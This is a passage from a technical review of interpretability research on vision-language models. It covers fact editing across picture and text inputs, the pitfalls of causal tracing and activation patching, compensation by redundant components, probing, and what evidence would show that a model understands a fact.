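| Qwen-VL | DECODE | 92.7 / 97.6 | 84.9 / 93.8 | 68.5 / 93.9 |

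DECODE best balances changing the fact with preserving other outputs, although its locality in InstructBLIP and LLaVA is only around 50. These scores show the failure in one direction, from the pair to text alone.

The largest failures are weak evidence about how models store facts. SERAC drops from nearly 100% to under 30%, but it doesn't edit the model's weights. It probably fails because its classifier doesn't match the text-only question with the stored edit. FiNE, which edits neurons, drops by between 4 points in LLaVA and 18 in InstructBLIP. Edits made by fine-tuning transfer to text almost completely but greatly reduce locality.

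The neuron overlap may also arise because adding any picture changes which neurons rank highest, whatever the picture shows. In InstructBLIP, the neurons for the picture with the name were almost the same as those for the picture without it (similarity 0.93). If the model had a separate pathway for names, some of that pathway's neurons should have appeared when the question included the name. Pairing the named question with an unrelated picture would help separate the two explanations.

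Another result makes it unlikely that the stores are strictly separate. Fu and colleagues edited the two groups one after the other. The table gives the reliability they reported after the first stage, when they had changed only one group.

| Model | Neurons edited so far | Text alone | Picture and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Text group | 88.7% | 60.7% |
| InstructBLIP | Visual group | 86.7% | 84.0% |
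| LLaVA-1.5 | Text group | 65.9% | 25.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Visual group | 63.9% | 88.5% |

Editing only the visual group changed the text-only answer almost as often as editing the text group did. The visual group therefore affects answers to text-only questions, despite the low overlap among the top-ranked neurons. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, especially in LLaVA, where editing the text group changed only about a quarter of the answers when a picture was present, even though the question still named the subject.

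## What can these methods not show?

Basu and colleagues define storage as holding facts in a model's weights, but they identify storage layers by copying activations. If copying a layer's clean output restores the answer "Seattle", that layer may have retrieved the city or passed on what an earlier layer retrieved. Causal tracing can give a high score in either case.

### Storing a fact or passing it on

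Suppose a toy model has two layers. Layer 1 receives the name of a landmark and outputs a score for Seattle and a score for Paris. Its weights contain the model's only facts: the Space Needle gives (3, 0) and the Eiffel Tower gives (0, 3). Layer 2 copies whatever it receives to the last position, where the model outputs the city with the higher score.

| Run | Output of layer 1 | Output of layer 2 | Answer |
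|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (Space Needle) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | Seattle |
| Corrupted (Eiffel Tower) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | Paris |
| Corrupted, layer 1 restored | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | Seattle |
| Corrupted, layer 2 restored | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | Seattle |

Restoring either layer fully recovers the answer, so the trace can't tell which one stores the fact.

Editing either layer could also make the model answer "Paris" for the Space Needle. But if layer 2 were edited to turn Seattle scores into Paris scores, the model would answer "Paris" for every other Seattle landmark too, including Pike Place Market.

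Hase and colleagues measure this kind of side effect on "neighbours", which are subjects with the same true answer as the edited one:

neighbourhood score = 1 − |p after − p before| / (0.5 + |p before − 0.5|)

Here p is the probability of the new answer for the neighbour, and the denominator is the largest possible change. A score of 1 would mean no change. If the edit raises the probability of "Paris" for Pike Place Market from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 1 − 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.10.

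A low score doesn't prove that the edited layer only passes facts on, because editing a layer that stores facts can also affect landmarks with similar keys. Copying weights into a model that lacks the facts, as Ko and colleagues did, tests this more directly.

### How the choice of corruption changes the result

Noise can disrupt the process that researchers are trying to trace. Zhang and Nanda showed this in GPT-2 small, a text-only model, with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the answer, "Mary", to the end. In ordinary runs, these heads put an average of 58% of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers added noise to the second "John", that share fell to 26%, and the other name received 21%.

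The researchers then restored the output of earlier heads that guide the copying. This fully recovered the answer's advantage when they had corrupted the sentence by replacing a name, but only about half of it when they had used noise. A study that used only noise could therefore underestimate those heads. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacing words produced more concentrated effects than noise did, so noise doesn't always give misleadingly strong results.

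*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) extends word replacement to pictures. Its method, NOTICE, uses pairs of pictures that differ in one property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The model has to choose between two answers, and the researchers copy activations from the puppy run into the goat run. Other pairs show faces with different expressions or objects in different states.

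In both BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding noise to the picture made only the last MLP layer stand out. Using matched pictures instead revealed effects in early and middle MLP layers. Changing one property of a photograph with an image generator gave similar results in BLIP, although the generator sometimes introduced errors such as extra fingers.

Golovanevsky and colleagues consider matched pictures more reliable than noisy ones partly because earlier studies also found that middle layers matter. This is weaker support than it seems, since one of those studies, Meng and colleagues' work on GPT-2 XL, itself used noise. Small repairs may also be part of the problem with noisy pictures, since Li and colleagues found clear effects with such pictures when they restored whole groups of visual tokens.

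Tracing with matched pictures can reveal only the effects of what differs between them. The puppy and goat pictures test recognition. Pairing the Space Needle with the Eiffel Tower would change both the landmark and its city, so the trace would mix the effects of identifying the landmark with those of recalling where it is.

NOTICE also identified attention heads with unusually large effects across all three datasets, whether the researchers changed the picture or the answer options. LLaVA had seven, and their attention maps suggest that they mainly reduce attention to a few patches that otherwise attract a lot of it. In BLIP, one head linked words to the matching parts of the picture, and another attended away from those parts. Patching shows that these heads affect the answer, but the descriptions of what they do rest on attention maps, which the researchers accept may not explain the model's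 predictions. The paper also lists one of LLaVA's seven heads as head 2 of layer 28 in the text but as head 7 in a table.

### Measuring the effect

The choice of measure can change which positions seem important. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the effects of MLP layers at the last token of a subject's name with those at its middle tokens. When they replaced the names, the effects at the last token were 4.33 times as large by probability, but only 1.22 times as large by the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. The evidence that models process a fact at the last token of the name is therefore much stronger when measured by probability.

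Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already lowered the answer's probability to 0.03, a harmful attention head can't lower it by more than 0.03. In GPT-2 small, this limit made one such head look unimportant, although its effect showed up in the logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words instead of adding noise where possible, measuring effects with the logit difference, and restoring single layers before trying windows of layers. They also suggest corrupting different parts of the prompt, since each can reveal different components. They tested only text models with up to 6 billion parameters, but the reasons for these recommendations don't depend on the type of input.

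The logit difference has a weakness too. A component that adds 2 to the scores of both "Seattle" and "Paris" leaves the difference unchanged, even if it helps the model answer with a city. Reporting both measures would make such cases easier to spot.

Researchers who estimate patching effects from gradients also need to check those estimates in each model. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared gradient estimates with direct patching in two robot-control models. The two methods agreed closely in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. Venhoff and colleagues relied on gradient estimates to compare layers in LLaVA, Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL, so direct patching would be a useful check.

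### When other components compensate

Suppose two attention heads can each carry "Seattle" to the last position. Blocking either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so an experiment that blocks one head at a time would make both wrongly appear unimportant.

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the main object in a picture. They blocked visual information in one attention head at a time by replacing the picture's keys and values with averages from 100 other pictures. In 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the picture's effect on the answer's score.

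They then blocked a random 75% of the heads at once, repeated this 10,000 times for each picture, and fitted a simple model to the results:

predicted score = b + Σ over heads n of θ(n) · x(n)

Here x(n) is 1 if head n is working and 0 if it is blocked, θ(n) is that head's estimated contribution, and b is a constant. On average, the predictions explained more than 77% of the variation in each of the ten multimodal models tested.

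The researchers used these estimates to rank the heads. Starting with all heads blocked, they counted how many they had to unblock to raise the score above 80% of normal. Starting with all heads working, they counted how many they had to block to bring it below 20%. The second count was much higher, and the difference grew with model size. A small group of heads can therefore be enough to produce the answer even if other groups can produce it too.

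Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether other heads changed their behaviour to compensate. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, found clearer evidence of compensation in LLaVA. They used the logit lens to see how well the visual tokens for an object's part, such as a cat's ear, could be decoded as the right word. They scored each token by the word's rank:

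score = 1 − log(rank) / log(vocabulary size)

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a word ranked eighth scores 80%, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that the right word came first 80% of the time.

The researchers then stopped the patches for that part from attending to the rest of the picture, either in the vision encoder, in the language backbone or in both. The table summarises the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

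| Where they blocked attention | Effect on identifying the part |
|---|---|
| Backbone | Slightly worse |
| Encoder | Worse at first, but the backbone recovered most of the loss |
| Both | Much worse, with little recovery |

Knockout measures how much a link matters while everything else is working, which can be much less than the link is able to contribute. For example, blocking attention only in the backbone has almost no effect on identifying parts, even though the backbone can do much of the identification when the encoder doesn't.

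When Takishita and colleagues blocked more encoder layers, the recovery happened later in the backbone, and some information never came back. They measured what the visual tokens encoded, so their result doesn't show that LLaVA's answers would recover equally well.

Part of what looks like compensation may already exist in the undamaged model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that some components in text models routinely oppose others. For example, head A might add 5 to the score for "Seattle" while head B responds by subtracting 2, for a total of 3. Removing head A would also remove head B's subtraction, so the score would fall by 3 instead of 5. The smaller drop could be mistaken for another component repairing part of the damage, although head B was only responding as usual.

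Another possible explanation for compensation is that a model reacts to any disturbance of a certain size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested this in a vision-only model by comparing the removal of a block with meaningless disturbances of the same size. The compensation depended on what the block computed, which is evidence against this explanation for that model.

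### Patches that create a new route

A patch can restore the right answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a later neuron would add "Seattle" if it received a certain vector, but no photograph ever produces that vector. Patching in that vector would make the model answer "Seattle" without showing how the model answers questions about photographs.

This may explain why Venhoff and colleagues corrected some of LLaVA's errors even when they patched in a text model's MLP outputs at random positions. Patching could also have changed some wrong answers to correct ones by chance.

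*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tests whether a successful patch needs specific content. Disabling layer 5 impaired the model's spatial reasoning, and the researchers tried to repair it by adding a vector at layer 6. A vector in the direction they had linked to vision and language recovered 8.0 percentage points. Vectors of the same length in 22 random directions recovered an average of 6.8 points, although individual results varied widely. The researchers suggest that restoring some of the lost signal strength was enough to help, whatever the vector's direction.

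The comparison with random directions doesn't show how the repair worked, but it shows that most of the benefit didn't require the proposed direction. Without this comparison, the 8.0-point gain would have looked like good evidence that that direction was responsible.

### Information that only the probe uses

Probes can find information that the model doesn't use, as Veikherman and colleagues' probes often did when LLaVA answered incorrectly. The results also depend on what researchers use to read the vectors. Takishita and colleagues found that LLaVA identified object parts much better than CLIP's text encoder did, although both used CLIP's image encoder. If they had tested only the text encoder, they might have concluded that the image vectors contained little information about parts. The comparison isn't exact, because they read individual visual tokens in LLaVA but used a single summary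 vector for each region in CLIP.

A powerful probe can also learn the task itself instead of revealing how the model organises information. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* describes an established check, called a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. If this probe does almost as well as the one trained on real labels, the original probe's accuracy is little evidence of how the model organises information. The check can't show whether the model uses the information, so researchers also need to change the information and see whether the model's answer changes.

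### Which questions and models the evidence covers

Most of the experiments use short answers and ordinary photographs, because it's easier to track the probability of one word than the quality of a long explanation.

| Study | Models examined internally | Task | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Ten, with 1–13 billion parameters | Name the main object in one word | 200 photographs, all answered correctly |
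| Takishita and colleagues | Four, with 1.1–13 billion parameters | Decode object parts from visual tokens | 567 photographs of animals and people |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Five, with 7–13 billion parameters | Answer a factual question | 100 correct answers per model for the layer comparison |

The computing time these experiments need also limits their size. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kim and colleagues needed about 0.81 hours on a graphics processor for each picture, or roughly 160 hours for 200 pictures. But they found similar attention heads when they reworded the question or used sketches and clip art, so that result doesn't depend on one prompt or on photographs alone.

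The type of question matters more. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found that visual information reached the last position mainly through the question. Kim and colleagues found that it went directly to the last position and to the word "ASSISTANT" just before it, and hardly at all to the question. Keeping only these direct links preserved 97.7% of the answer's score, but they had already limited the test to the most important heads.

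One possible reason is that Kim and colleagues always asked for the main object, while Zhang and colleagues' questions usually named the objects to examine. The model can use the positions of words such as "door" and "bed" to collect information about particular parts of the picture. Asking both kinds of question about the same photographs would test this explanation.

Studying only correct answers leaves out failures, in which the model may use different components or information may stop partway along the same route. Some correct answers are lucky guesses, especially when the model chooses between two options.

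The evidence covers few large models. Krojer and colleagues read visual tokens in models with up to 34 billion parameters, but most of the interventions used models with 13 billion or fewer. The robot models that Wulff and Cangelosi examined in 2026 have language and vision components of only around 2 to 3 billion parameters. If redundancy keeps growing with size, blocking one component at a time will reveal less in larger models.

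Outside researchers can usually test only the answers of closed models. In the benchmark by Venhoff and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both did slightly worse when given pictures than when given names, but researchers can't tell from this result whether the drop has the same cause as in LLaVA.

### What would show that a model understands a fact?

A model that outputs "Seattle" for one photograph of the Space Needle may have learned very little about the tower. It would be better evidence if the model consistently used the fact that the tower is in Seattle in situations that rule out simpler explanations.

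| Test | Example | Simpler explanation it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Another photograph | The tower at night, seen from below | The model recognised one familiar picture |
| The name alone | "Which city is the Space Needle in?" | The model found a clue in the photograph |
| A paraphrase | "Where would I go to visit this building?" | The model responded to one wording |
| A similar subject | A photograph of a tower in another city | The model answers "Seattle" for any tower |
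| An inference | "Which state is this tower in?" | The model linked the tower only to the word "Seattle" |

Models often fail such tests. Vo and colleagues' models sometimes recognised an entity in a picture but could give a fact about it only from its name. These cases are evidence against a single, fully connected store of facts that the model can use equally well from a picture or a name. They don't show that the model understands nothing about the entity, since people also sometimes recognise a building without remembering where it is.

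Interventions can provide evidence that answers alone don't. For example, the model might answer "Washington" when asked for the tower's state because it works out the state from the city, or because it learned the state separately. Researchers could edit the tower's city to Portland and ask for the state again. If the answer changed to "Oregon" while answers about other Seattle landmarks stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the model works out the state from the city. If the answer stayed "Washington", the model might have stored the state separately, or the edit might have changed only the answer to the original question.

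Knowing how a model produces an answer doesn't settle whether it understands, because people disagree about what understanding requires. Someone who thinks reliable use of facts is enough would give most weight to the behavioural tests, while someone who thinks the facts must also be connected in the right way would care whether the model used the city to find the state. Finding that an MLP layer retrieves a stored association doesn't rule out understanding on either view, since any system that remembers facts needs some way to retrieve them.

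Wulff and Cangelosi note that their experiments on robot models show whether and where language affects the action, "not whether it is interpreted correctly". Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had a large effect on the models' predicted movements, while naming an object that wasn't in the scene had comparatively little effect. But a robot's movements could depend heavily on the word "left" even if the robot moved in the wrong direction.
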